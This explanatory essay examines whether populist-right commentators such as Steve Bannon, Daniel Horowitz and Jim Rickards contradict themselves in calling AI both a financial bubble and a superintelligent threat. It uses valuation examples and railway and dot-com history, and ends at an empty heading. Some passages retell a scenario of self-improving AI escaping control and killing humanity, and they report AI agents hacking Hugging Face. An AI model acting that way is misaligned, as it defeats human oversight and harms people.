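# AI as Hype and AI as Superintelligent Threat in Populist-Right Commentary

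## What are the two claims, and who makes them?

Commentators on the populist right in the United States make two kinds of complaint about artificial intelligence (AI). They say the AI industry is a bubble, a scam or the work of people who don't know what they are doing. They also warn that the industry may build machines that end human control of the world. The best known of these commentators is Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the political podcast *War Room*.

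On 6 November 2025 Bannon told his audience that the technology industry's "boy geniuses" were "completely and totally incompetent" outside a very narrow area of tech. *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025), published by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, includes a transcript of the clip. Bannon does not mention AI in it. Media Matters put the word in its headline, though his complaint that "we made the bet on" these people for the economy makes that the natural reading. Just after the AmFest conference in December 2025, he told the technology writer Jon Stokes, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), that AI was "the most important thing that's happening in the history of the homo sapiens".

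It is odd for Bannon to make both claims, because if nobody should trust these people to do anything, it is unclear how they could bring about the largest event in human history. This matters beyond Bannon's audience because campaigners against the gravest risks of AI have begun to appear at events with him. In September 2026, he and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at a Washington conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks from powerful technologies, according to Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).

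### The populist right and the tech right

The populist right is the nationalist, anti-establishment wing of the American right. It has distrusted large technology firms and Wall Street since well before ChatGPT appeared. The tech right is made up of right-wing investors, founders and officials who favour fast AI development with light regulation. Its leading figures include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the investor David Sacks, who served as Trump's "AI czar". Both wings backed Trump in 2024 and want to influence him.

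*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, by Luke Nicastro, an editor at a conservative magazine, gives the most useful account of the dispute. It was published in The American Conservative in August 2026. His "Skeptics" come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the right. They worry about job losses, a small elite gathering vast power, and what chatbots do to children. Bannon calls the outcome they fear "technofeudalism". The techno-optimists expect cures for diseases and very fast growth, and many of them think any hesitation could let China dominate the century. They therefore support pre-emption, a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Nicastro considers them the smallest camp, but the one with the most money and the best access to the White House. Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. They are pro-business by habit and usually side with the optimists, but either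 camp might still win them over.

Nicastro's Skeptics are a somewhat wider group than the populist right, since he counts establishment governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among them. His list of their worries includes jobs, children and concentrated power, but not superintelligence. Bannon's fear for the human species may therefore be a minority view even among his allies.

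The hostility between the wings is real. By September 2025 the rift between the "tech right" and social conservatives had become "a gaping chasm", according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* gave the partnership of technologists and traditional conservatives an obituary that dated both its start and its end to 2025. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes Bannon on the "huge, almost unbridgeable differences" between his faction and Musk's. Other critics are gentler. One essayist in The American Conservative allows that many of the tech founders are patriotic and brilliant, and wants conservatives to listen to them without letting them govern. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate whom Stokes interviewed along with Bannon, supports AI research and AI in medicine, but said of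 the investor, "I don't like Peter Thiel being at the head of my coalition".

### The outlets

*War Room* is the centre of the populist campaign against AI. Bannon created it in 2019 and broadcasts for about four hours every weekday and more briefly on Saturdays. It regularly ranks among the country's ten most popular political podcasts. A video version runs on Real America's Voice, a cable and streaming channel owned by Robert Sigg.

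Blaze Media grew out of the subscription television network that the talk-radio host Glenn Beck started after he left Fox News in 2011, and much of its audience came with him. Beck's company, Mercury Radio Arts, still owns it.

ZeroHedge is a libertarian, far-right financial blog. Daniel Ivandjiiski, a Bulgarian-born former investment banker, founded it in January 2009 and still edits it. Its owner on record is a Bulgarian company, ABC Media Limited. The blog is almost always gloomy about markets, and its writers have called many things besides AI a bubble, which is a reason to be cautious about their claim that AI is one.

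Breitbart is a privately held news site that Bannon ran until 2018. Of the people who regularly get news there, 78% are 50 or over and 2% are under 30 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Tucker Carlson, whom Fox News fired in 2023, now has a podcast, *The Tucker Carlson Show*, and a company, the Tucker Carlson Network, whose audience is somewhat younger (63% are 50 or over). Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*, surveyed 9,482 adults in March 2025 and found that 9% of Republicans regularly got news from Carlson's network, against 1% of Democrats. Fox News reached 57% of Republicans. The survey did not cover *War Room*, Blaze Media or ZeroHedge, so it can't rank them, but the figures for Carlson's network suggest that an outlet can matter a great deal in this argument and still reach only a modest part of its own party.

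The American Conservative is smaller still. The Japanese analysis site INODS UNVEIL, in *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」* (2026), describes it as a small-to-mid-sized opinion magazine. A nonprofit, the American Ideas Institute, publishes it.

None of these outlets has a single view of AI. In September 2026, three staff members of The American Conservative debated in *TAC Right Now* (2026) whether regulation would do more harm than AI itself. Stokes, whom Blaze Media published at length, is a better example. He helps to run an AI start-up, thinks that the panic over data centres' water use is "essentially fake" and does not expect superintelligence. It is therefore safer to attribute views to particular people than to an outlet such as the Blaze.

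### Superintelligence, catastrophic risk and bubbles

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Stokes retells the standard account of how one might arise, which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers build a system roughly as capable as a person. The system rewrites its own code and retrains its own network, which makes it slightly better at improving itself. It repeats this until its intellect is as far above ours as ours is above an insect's. It then no longer needs people and, even without hating them, might kill them all as a side effect of pursuing a goal they could not understand.

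Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. This includes a world in which everybody survives but nobody can ever again overrule the machines, which seems to be part of what Bannon has in mind when he says that "you can't unwind this". Mass unemployment or chatbots that make teenagers lonely would not count by themselves.

In a bubble, investors price assets well above what their likely future earnings justify. Suppose investors pay $100 for a share because they expect the company to earn $10 a year on it, but it keeps earning $2. The share price will eventually fall sharply. This could happen because the product is bad, or because it is excellent but rivals sell it too cheaply for anyone to make a profit. If the company borrowed to build its data centres, its lenders may also lose money, unless the government has provided a backstop,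 which is a guarantee to cover lenders' losses if a borrower fails.

### Six claims

People use "AI is hype" and "AI is a threat" to express at least six opinions, and most of the confusion comes from switching between them.

Two are about money. The *valuation claim* is that investors have priced or financed AI companies and data centres beyond what these will earn. Stokes makes it in passing when he wonders whether developers will put up trillions of dollars' worth of planned data centres "before the investment bubble pops". The *demand claim* is that few people want AI and that subsidy or promotion keeps it going. Stokes attacks one version of this claim, the idea that venture capitalists are forcing AI on a public that doesn't use it.

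Stokes makes the most direct charge of inconsistency that anyone has made from inside these outlets. He points out that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and that the servers his own company rents are always overloaded. "You can't have it both ways", he tells the critics: either AI is a fake bubble that nobody wants, or everyone is using it and it will use up all the electricity. This works fairly well against someone who says both that nobody uses AI and that its users will drain the grid, although a company can also burn a lot of power training a model that flops. But the phrase "fake bubble" conflates price with demand. In his own article, Stokes thinks both that demand is enormous and that there is an investment bubble. Those views are compatible, because a firm can fill its servers by charging less than its costs.

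A *capability claim* is about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do in the future. Stokes makes a claim about the present when he writes that it is "still very hard" to get reliable, high-quality work out of the models without a lot of human oversight. He later says that his start-up has stopped hiring programmers below the most senior level because Anthropic's AI model Claude does the work of whole teams of junior ones. These statements can both be true, since writing clean code and writing accurate prose are different jobs, but "AI doesn't work" is too vague if it doesn't specify the task. Capability claims can also become outdated. By August 2026, Nicastro could write in The American Conservative that few people still doubted the sophistication of what AI can do.

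Forecasts about AI can be skeptical or bullish. Stokes says he doesn't particularly believe in superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do.

The *sincerity claim* is that AI companies do not believe what they say and say it to raise money or win favourable rules. Amodei has summed up his critics' view: "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up." Stokes partly agrees with them. He notes that a man who predicts that AI will do everyone's job is also telling investors that his market is the entire world's labour, and that the big companies' talk of danger helps their case for being the only ones fit to build the technology. A motive doesn't prove that Amodei is lying, and Stokes, who thinks that AI will take many junior jobs, doesn't accuse him of it.

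The second claim, the *danger claim*, is that AI could dominate, replace or destroy humanity. "We are summoning the demon", Bannon told Stokes. Joe Allen, who has covered these subjects for *War Room*, uses the language of border control. Smith (2026) reports in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Allen told a hard-right crowd on 9 September 2026 that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was apparently referring to the OpenAI agents that had hacked the website Hugging Face that summer.

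Religious language does not reliably identify who makes this claim. Bannon describes superintelligence itself as a demon. Bovard also calls the technology demonic, but she means that ordinary chatbots may corrupt the people who talk to them, and she told Stokes that she is "not a complete doomer on AI".

Whether a commentator contradicts himself depends on which of the six positions he takes. The claims that AI stocks will crash and that AI may one day kill everyone seem compatible, since one is about prices and the other is about machines. But he contradicts himself if he says that AI will never amount to much and that it will wipe out humanity. Some combinations are harder to judge. A commentator who finds today's systems stupid but dreads their successors needs a reason to expect the improvement, and one who thinks companies invented the danger to impress investors needs his own reason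 to believe in it.

Bannon's remark of 6 November is a judgement of the people building AI, so it fits none of the six claims exactly. It comes closest to the valuation claim, in the line about having bet the economy on them. He also called them "out of control", and incompetent people in charge of a dangerous technology are a reason for more alarm. The remark is still in some tension with what he told Stokes, because less able builders are less likely to reach superintelligence. But the two would contradict each other only if he meant that the builders are too inept to build anything that matters, and he didn't say that in the clip.

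## What have these outlets actually said?

A commentator who calls AI both a scam and a threat to the species should explain to his audience how those claims fit together. But when an outlet publishes each claim from a different commentator, it is airing a disagreement, and there is nothing wrong with that. For example, Daniel Horowitz, a Blaze Media podcaster who thinks the AI boom is a scam, isn't responsible for what Steve Bannon told Blaze Media's magazine about demons.

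The statements below are selected examples, mostly from 2025 and 2026. They can't show how often anyone made a given claim, or which claim an outlet's audience hears more. That would take a systematic count of what each outlet broadcasts and prints, and it is unclear whether such a count exists. In the second half of 2026, the right-wing newsletter PolitiBrawl described "a huge split over artificial intelligence" in conservative media, but this was its writer's impression from an informal look at a few "top voices."

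### *War Room*

In June 2025, Salon quoted Bannon warning about the dangers of AI on a recent episode of his show. He predicted "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and said "the most irresponsible people" were bringing it about, partly for money and power and partly because they wanted to live for ever. "It must be stopped", he said.

Bannon's evidence was largely what the people building AI had said. He called Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, horsemen of the apocalypse, and told listeners that these men were already talking about a "Big Bang" for AI. Even his best-known line came from Musk, who said in a 2014 interview that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", eleven years before Bannon said much the same to Blaze Media. Relying on an opponent's words can be reasonable when they count against him, but it is less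 so when he gains from being believed.

Joe Allen of *War Room* was more measured that summer. Salon asked him about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and its progress runs out of control. He said that Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site InfoWars, took the idea "entirely too seriously", while ordinary conservatives either hadn't heard of the technology or didn't care about it. He said large numbers of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims fell in between and felt "enormous apprehension". Allen took Bannon's talk of horsemen as a figure of speech. Bannon had also called transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and Allen thought he meant this more literally than Allen himself would.

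Allen's remark about Jones is not a claim that AI is hype, since he didn't say the singularity was impossible or that the companies had made it up. A person can think Jones exaggerates the odds of a disaster and still think the odds are high enough to justify a ban, which Allen was arguing for by October.

Some guests on *War Room* have made strong claims about what AI can do without making the danger claim. The writer Naomi Wolf spoke to Bannon in 2025 from a conference in Delhi, and the newsletter seemorerocks reposted an account of the conversation in *Naomi Wolf*. Wolf said that technology insiders were preparing for "a world almost without workers" and that, in one job after another, 85% of workers would soon have no purpose. She argued that the United States needed its own "sovereign AI" because whoever had the best system would win all the wars. Her argument for winning a race is hard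 to reconcile with Bannon's view that the whole thing must be stopped, though neither of them was calling AI hype.

#### The broadcast of 22 October 2025

The two claims clash most clearly in a single hour of *War Room*. On 22 October 2025, Allen and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued on the programme for prohibiting superintelligence. Their case required superintelligence to be possible as well as dangerous, since there is little point in prohibiting something that nobody could ever build.

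In the same hour, Bannon promoted the financial writer Jim Rickards, who had written in July that "superintelligence will never arrive".

The machine transcript of the broadcast swaps the speakers' names, so a sentence under one man's name may belong to another. This makes it a poor source of quotations. The broad outline of who argued for the ban and whose work Bannon promoted is more reliable.

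Rickards's own position is clearer, since he has published it several times. *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive* (Rickards, 2025) made the valuation claim first. It said that the stock market had "the look and feel of a super-bubble" and that a crash could bring it down by half or more. Rickards advised readers to hold fewer shares and more cash but not to bet on a fall, because the bubble could outlast anyone's expectations. No share price could refute this forecast, because it allows the crash to come at any time.

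In the same article, Rickards accepted that AI was revolutionary and would make some jobs obsolete. He also noted that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, which counts against the demand claim. But he argued that AI would never surpass people because computers can only find and connect what humans already know. He also made a version of the sincerity claim, writing that Altman looked like "just another Silicon Valley salesman".

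Less than four weeks before the broadcast, Rickards returned to the theme in *Superintelligence is Beyond Reach* (2025), while insisting that there was "no doubt about the power of AI". He was still attacking AI companies' valuations the following summer. *AI's Hidden Problem Isn't Chips. It's Electricity* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a marketing release for one of his presentations, quotes his objection that their prices "assume AI growth will be exponential".

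Rickards used the word "superintelligence" with less scorn in earlier years. In *Should You Fear AI?*, written while Tucker Carlson was still at Fox News, he described visiting a supercomputer for a project to apply "generalized superintelligence and AI to national security". He presumably meant something more modest by the term. He does not think AI is harmless, either. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, James Altucher recalls discussing with him the kind of nuclear scare in which a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved a false alarm that a machine would have acted on.

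If Rickards is right about superintelligence, Tegmark and Allen want to outlaw something nobody can make. The law would be useless, but it would do little harm unless enforcing it got in the way of ordinary research. If Tegmark and Allen are right, Rickards's readers, who are preparing for a bad year in the markets, should be preparing for something far worse.

A listener couldn't accept both positions, so the episode is good evidence that *War Room* gives its audience incompatible accounts of the future. But Bannon didn't contradict himself merely by promoting Rickards, and the promotion is weak evidence of what he believes. He might think Rickards is right about markets and wrong about computers, and broadcasters also promote people for reasons other than agreement, including commercial ones.

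#### Bannon after October

Bannon himself added to the hype side two weeks later, in his "boy geniuses" speech of 6 November. The Media Matters clip begins with his complaint about "a new aristocracy for MAGA", a complaint that these men were gaining rank in his own movement. He then turned to the economy and gave "a storm warning".

Bannon doesn't name OpenAI in the clip, but a populist who warned that week about the country's economic bet on the technology industry was very probably talking about AI spending. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported the same day that Altman denied wanting federal guarantees for his company's data centres. An OpenAI executive had suggested the day before that the government might help with the financing. If Bannon did mean AI, he was making a loose claim about valuation, with no figures and no prediction of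 a crash beyond the storm warning.

In a December interview, Bannon called AI the most important thing in the history of the species. As Blaze Media reported it, he again cited the tech leaders' own words as evidence, this time a prediction that AI would "make all the decisions" in less than ten years. Two of his objections have little to do with superintelligence. He said the fundamental question was "Who controls the country?", the tech bros or the American people. That is a complaint about which humans are in charge, since a machine beyond human control would answer to neither. He also objected on religious grounds that men were usurping the work of the Holy Spirit, which would apply even to a perfectly obedient machine. His case that superintelligence itself is dangerous rests on two remarks, that we are summoning a demon and that nobody can reverse the process afterwards.

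By 2026 he and Allen were describing an actual product in these terms. *Episode 5284*, a machine summary of a *War Room* broadcast, attributes to Allen the statement that Anthropic had built "the ultimate cyber weapon", or perhaps "a non-human mind that excels at hacking", as capable as the best humans. It quotes Bannon as adding that the system "taught itself how to do this". The summary may get some names wrong, as the October transcript did. If the attributions are right, the two men were making a very strong claim about what AI could already do, even though Bannon had called the industry incompetent outside a narrow area of technology. He could reply that hacking lies inside that area, but building superintelligence would too, so the insult would lose most of what made it reassuring.

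In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Bannon questioned their motives. According to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he argued that new rules could give the largest companies a "moat", meaning protection against competitors, and let them shift financial risk onto the public. This is part of the sincerity claim. He accused the companies of wanting favourable rules but didn't accuse them of inventing the danger, which would have been hard to reconcile with his own call for immediate executive action. He also acknowledged that the technology "has some real upsides".

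Bannon is therefore the best example of one speaker who treats AI as both hype and threat, but the evidence that he sees it as hype is weak. He has called the builders incompetent, doubted their motives and warned about the money. He never says in these statements that AI doesn't work, that nobody wants it or that superintelligence is out of reach. Those claims would be hard to reconcile with his alarm, and Rickards made the last one.

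### Blaze Media

Horowitz, a senior editor for Blaze News and host of the podcast *Conservative Review*, made a much fuller case than Bannon has that AI is hype. He wrote Blaze Media's *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays* in November 2025, about a week after the OpenAI executive's remark on a government backstop.

Horowitz began with OpenAI's finances, writing that its "debt-to-revenue ratio looks like a Ponzi scheme". The comparison is poor, because the operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money and pretends it is profit. A company that owes far more than it earns may be reckless, but that alone doesn't make it a Ponzi scheme, and Horowitz offered no evidence that OpenAI was running one. He made a better case with his figures. OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and $1.4 trillion in commitments, and its partner Oracle had debts of 453% of its equity.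 From these he concluded that a crash was certain and that Washington would rescue the companies as it had rescued the banks in 2008.

Horowitz also made the demand claim, arguing that a technology people truly wanted wouldn't need favours from taxpayers and that smartphones had sold well without any. But governments subsidise farming even though people want food. A company may get a subsidy because it has good lobbyists, or because it is building faster than private lenders are comfortable with, rather than because it lacks customers. The overloaded servers that Jon Stokes described in the same group's magazine also count against the claim.

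Horowitz said less about present capability. He denied in passing that AI was "transforming productivity" and blamed the rise in share prices on collusion between Wall Street and Washington. He accused Altman of lying only about not wanting public money, and cited a letter of 27 October in which OpenAI asked the White House for help that included loans and loan guarantees. He did not discuss whether Altman sincerely believes that he is building superintelligence.

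#### Does Horowitz make the danger claim?

Despite its apocalyptic title, Horowitz's podcast episode *The AI Data-Center Tower of Babel Against Humanity* (2025) dealt with chatbots that bring in barely any revenue and "Enron-style accounting", according to its description. Horowitz and his guest Brian Jacobson, who trains language models, also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. They objected to the pursuit of AGI because it was "unsustainable".

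By the following spring, Horowitz's position had hardened but not changed direction. In *The Great AI Lie*, Horowitz (2026) called the AI boom a "scam" that was destroying the country's land, energy and manufacturing. He now described the pursuit of AGI as "insolvent", a word that suggests he did not fear AGI taking over the world.

Horowitz does have a dystopia, but it doesn't require a machine that can think. In Blaze Media's *The 3 biggest lies justifying massive AI data centers debunked* he warned of a "techno-feudalism, where we own nothing". Bannon uses almost the same word for what he fears, but Horowitz's feudal lords are technology moguls who take land from everyone else by buying up farms and ranches for data centres. Blaze Media's *Forget Greenland — we’re losing the real green land that feeds America* states his complaint most plainly, that elites are trading farmland for cloud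 computing and leaving the country hungrier.

He even wants more AI, provided that it consists of narrow systems that run on local devices instead of in giant data centres. His example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. His guest on that programme, Michael Cation, agreed and recommended "fractal computing" as one alternative. Cation was not a disinterested expert, since he is the chief executive of a company called Fractal Web.

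Neither the column nor the published summaries of these programmes show Horowitz claiming that AI is a superintelligent threat, though he may have said so somewhere in his many hours of broadcasting. In these sources, he is a consistent critic of AI hype who worries about land, electricity and public money.

#### The danger claim in Blaze Media's pages

Blaze Media has printed the danger claim, but it was quoting Bannon. Stokes, who reported the claim, mocked it by comparing talk of summoning demons to boys with flashlights telling each other ghost stories around a campfire. It would therefore be misleading to say that the magazine endorsed the claim.

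Rachel Bovard, who contributed to the same article, had told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity". Her use of "existential" is easy to misread, because people who worry about catastrophic risk use the word to mean that humanity might die out or permanently lose its future. Bovard was talking about dignity, which people could lose while still alive, numerous and nominally in charge. She also told the conference that AI would be "the defining problem-solving technology of the 21st century", so she doesn't dismiss it as hype either.

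One Blaze Media opinion piece comes close to joining the two sides. *Almonds feed a people AI feeds a machine* complains that governments "shower data-center projects with subsidies" and says the only question that matters is whether the thing under construction "serves human beings or controls them". That last phrase would be the danger claim if it meant that AI itself might come to control people, but it is too vague to count. The thing under construction is a data centre, and its owners could use it to control people even if the AI obeyed them.

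Glenn Beck, whose company owns Blaze Media, has sounded more alarmed than Horowitz. In a conversation with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, Beck compared AI to a nuclear weapon that several governments were racing to get first without thinking about the consequences, according to PolitiBrawl's paraphrase. The comparison comes right after a reminder that Washington and the technology companies had worked together to censor conservatives, so Beck may have feared what a government would do with AI more than what AI would do by itself. In the same conversation, he announced that he planned to double his staff using AI. This implies that he thinks the technology works, even if he also thinks it is dangerous.

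### ZeroHedge

ZeroHedge joined in during the same week as Bannon, shortly before Horowitz's column came out. Its *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI* asked how to tell when a bubble is about to burst or an enormous corporate fraud is about to unravel. It pointed to Enron and Lehman Brothers, whose bosses had attacked the market and the people betting against them shortly before their companies collapsed. Altman had just offered to find a buyer for the shares of an investor who asked him how OpenAI could pay for its commitments. The article conceded, "It may not be that dire just yet."

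The complaint was that the AI companies were paying one another. Nvidia, which makes the chips, had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had committed to filling its data centres with Nvidia's chips. This is a serious version of the valuation claim, and unlike the comparison with Enron, it can be true even if nobody committed a crime.

The same article contains a joke that suggests the opposite. An OpenAI executive had said that people weren't excited enough about the "practical implications" of AI. ZeroHedge's writer said these were "putting 150 million people out of work, but let's ignore that". If this meant Americans, it would be nearly everyone in the country who has a job. The line is a sneer and perhaps doesn't deserve much weight. Taken literally, though, it is a very bullish claim about AI's future capability in an article about a bubble. That claim is compatible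 with a bubble, because investors can overpay even for a machine that does everyone's job, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that the product is worthless.

ZeroHedge's *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* repeats the blog's 14 October 2025 forecast that AI was "the new global arms race" and that governments would eventually pay for it. On this theory, the state will take over funding when private investors run out of patience, because it can't let China win. The writer worried about currency debasement and energy shortages rather than the dangers of an arms race.

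None of this is a claim that AI is dangerous, and there is no ZeroHedge statement of that claim to compare with it. ZeroHedge may well have helped spread Rickards's doubts, since a newsletter that reposted his July article credited the tip to "ZH", presumably ZeroHedge. That would only be another example of the blog promoting the view that AI is hype.

### Carlson, Breitbart and The American Conservative

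Tucker Carlson appears in this record as an interviewer. While at Fox News, he talked at length with Musk about AI, and Rickards noted that Musk "didn't have an optimistic take". He later interviewed Altman, who told him that customer-service workers would lose their jobs to AI, according to Blaze Media. Carlson's choice of guests suggests that he finds the subject important, but the views they expressed are not necessarily his.

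Neither Luke Nicastro's account of the split on the right nor the staff debate about regulation, both in The American Conservative, includes one contributor calling the industry a bubble and another warning of the end of human control. There is no dated statement from Breitbart making either claim. These gaps are weak evidence about what the three outlets have published, since each has published a great deal, and it would be unfair to attribute both claims to any of them by association.

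Tim Pool, a podcaster outside these outlets, shows how easily a commentator can be misclassified. According to PolitiBrawl, Pool pointed to Musk's predictions of humanoid robots and of superintelligence by 2031, and warned that workers might have only a year or two left to build up capital. He fears that the owners of the machines will take all the income, a scenario in which the owners are still in control. His view could be mistaken for the danger claim because he expects superintelligence and is frightened.

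### The statements side by side

The table lists the pairs that the evidence supports. Only the first row has the same speaker on both sides. Rickards's claims in the second row come from his articles, not from what he said on the programme.

| Case | Speaker or outlet | AI as hype | AI as threat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker on both sides | Steve Bannon | 6 November 2025: the builders are incompetent and the economy has bet on them (nearest to valuation). September 2026: the companies want a "moat" (part of sincerity) | June 2025: the greatest transformation in history "must be stopped". December 2025: "We are summoning the demon" (danger) | Media Matters; NPR; Salon; Blaze Media |
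| Different people, one outlet | *War Room*, 22 October 2025 | Jim Rickards, whose work Bannon promoted: a super-bubble, superintelligence "will never arrive", Altman as salesman (valuation, future capability, sincerity) | Max Tegmark and Joe Allen: prohibit superintelligence (danger, future capability) | For Rickards's claims, Rickards |
| Different people, one outlet | Blaze Media | Daniel Horowitz, November 2025: "Ponzi scheme", no viable market, no transformation of productivity (valuation, demand, present capability) | Bannon in Stokes's article, December 2025 (danger) | Blaze Media for Horowitz; Blaze Media for Bannon |
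| One side only | ZeroHedge, November 2025 | Comparisons with Enron and Lehman Brothers, circular deals (valuation) | None found | ZeroHedge |
| One side only | Glenn Beck, second half of 2026 | None found | AI resembles a nuclear weapon (probably danger) | PolitiBrawl |

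## Can AI be a financial bubble and still lead to superintelligence?

Jim Rickards thinks that AI shares are in a super-bubble and that superintelligence will never arrive. It is tempting to treat these as one opinion, as though a crash would prove that the machines were never going to amount to much. The argument would go like this:

1. If AI is a bubble, it will turn out much less capable than its promoters claim.
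2. If AI turns out much less capable than its promoters claim, it will never threaten humanity.
3. Therefore, if AI is a bubble, it will never threaten humanity.

Premise 2 is shaky, since a machine could fall well short of the sales pitch and still be dangerous. Premise 1 is weaker still, because a technology that works can earn its investors too little. Rivals may undercut one another, or a company may borrow at rates it can't afford or build its data centres five years too early.

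Prices can also change a lot while the technology stays the same. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the podcast host Jon Bateman interviews Ed Zitron, a technology writer who was among the first to call AI a bubble. Bateman asks whether he has to "believe that the tech sucks" to agree, or could think that investors have gone mad over a sound technology. Zitron replies that the finances are bad enough to override any hope for the technology. But he also says that the models "aren't getting better" and will pretty much always be what they are today.

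Those are separate arguments, and only the claim about the models would reassure anyone who fears superintelligence. That claim also looks weaker now, because less than a year later OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't make Zitron's calculations of OpenAI's losses in 2025 any less accurate. A commentator who calls AI a bubble because he thinks the models have hit a ceiling can't easily go on to warn about superintelligence, but one who is worried about the debts can.

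### A worked example

Suppose investors value AI firms at $1 trillion in total, and only three things can happen to the firms. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.

| Outcome | Chance | What the firms prove to be worth | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms succeed | 25% | $2,000 billion | $500 billion |
| The firms disappoint | 70% | $300 billion | $210 billion |
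| A superintelligence escapes control and pays shareholders nothing | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | $710 billion |

The firms are worth $710 billion on average, so investors have overpaid by $290 billion and the valuation claim is true. The example also includes a 5% chance of losing control of the world, which most people would consider an outrageous risk, so a version of the danger claim is true without contradicting the valuation claim.

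A chance of superintelligence could make the shares more valuable, but only if superintelligence paid the shareholders. To justify the price, the 5% outcome would have to supply the missing $290 billion in expected value, so it would have to pay $5.8 trillion if it happened. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners might well earn that much or more, and an investor who expects one can reasonably deny that there is a bubble. But the machine that Steve Bannon says he fears would not pay shareholders, so the chance of it does not justify the price.

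More danger of this kind makes the shares worth less. If the chance of a runaway superintelligence rose to 10% and the chance of disappointment fell to 65%, the firms' expected value would drop to $695 billion. An investor might ignore the outcome in which he dies, since money would be useless to him then, but he should still value the firms at only about $747 billion, far below what he paid.

The example also shows why a crash is weaker evidence of a bubble than it seems. If investors paid the fair price of $710 billion, they would still have a 75% chance of losing more than half their money. Such a loss would seem to vindicate people who had predicted a crash, even though investors hadn't overpaid.

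### Railways and dot-coms

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845. In 1846, Parliament passed more than 260 acts authorising new lines. By 1850, the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, and promoters had abandoned many of the planned routes. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and the Victorians later reorganised much of their economy around it.

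Construction continued for a while after the crash, partly because of how the companies sold their shares. Buyers paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it. Construction spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, while many shareholders were still paying for lines they no longer wanted to own.

The dot-com crash was even worse for investors. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell more than 90%. But the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2010. Someone who said in 1999 that internet shares were far too expensive and that the internet would badly damage the newspaper business would have been right about both.

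Some investors now expect AI to go the same way. A columnist in NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* predicts that AI makers will become something like utilities, as railway and telephone companies did, and that the businesses that use AI will earn the long-term profits. He points out that refrigeration made fortunes for Coke and Pepsi. This is only one man's forecast, but it is a coherent account of how AI could transform the economy while most of the people who financed it do badly.

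### Stokes's objection

Jon Stokes complained in Blaze Media's magazine that critics call AI a bubble "nobody wants" and also say that it will consume all our electricity. But he took the electricity problem seriously. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4% of the country's consumption. Stokes estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of this, which is only about 0.8% of the national total, but he cited a projection that data centres' consumption would more than double by 2030. He didn't expect better chips to solve the problem, because cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it.

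The objection applies to Daniel Horowitz's column of November 2025, which denied that there was enough demand to support the build-out and also complained that data centres were driving up electricity bills. Horowitz could reply that companies are building for customers who will never come, and that an underused data centre still needs a connection to the grid. But customers have come, and the claim that nobody wants AI is false. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. They included more than half of the Fortune 500.

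Zitron has a better version of the demand claim. He accepts that people use AI but thinks that companies sell it below cost, and he predicts a "subprime AI crisis" when they have to charge the full price. A restaurant that sells $30 steaks for $10 will be full every night, but that shows very little about how many people would pay $30. For the same reason, the overloaded servers that Stokes cites don't refute Zitron's argument.

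But Zitron's objection is about whether the companies can earn enough to justify their cost, so it supports the valuation claim, which Stokes's argument does not refute.

He does have a point against people who predict both an imminent crash and an overloaded power grid. Stokes cited a Deloitte estimate that AI data centres could need 123 gigawatts by 2035, up from four in 2024. Building them would require continued investment, so a commentator who thinks the money is about to run out should expect many of them never to open and should lower his forecast of electricity use.

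### The backstop affair

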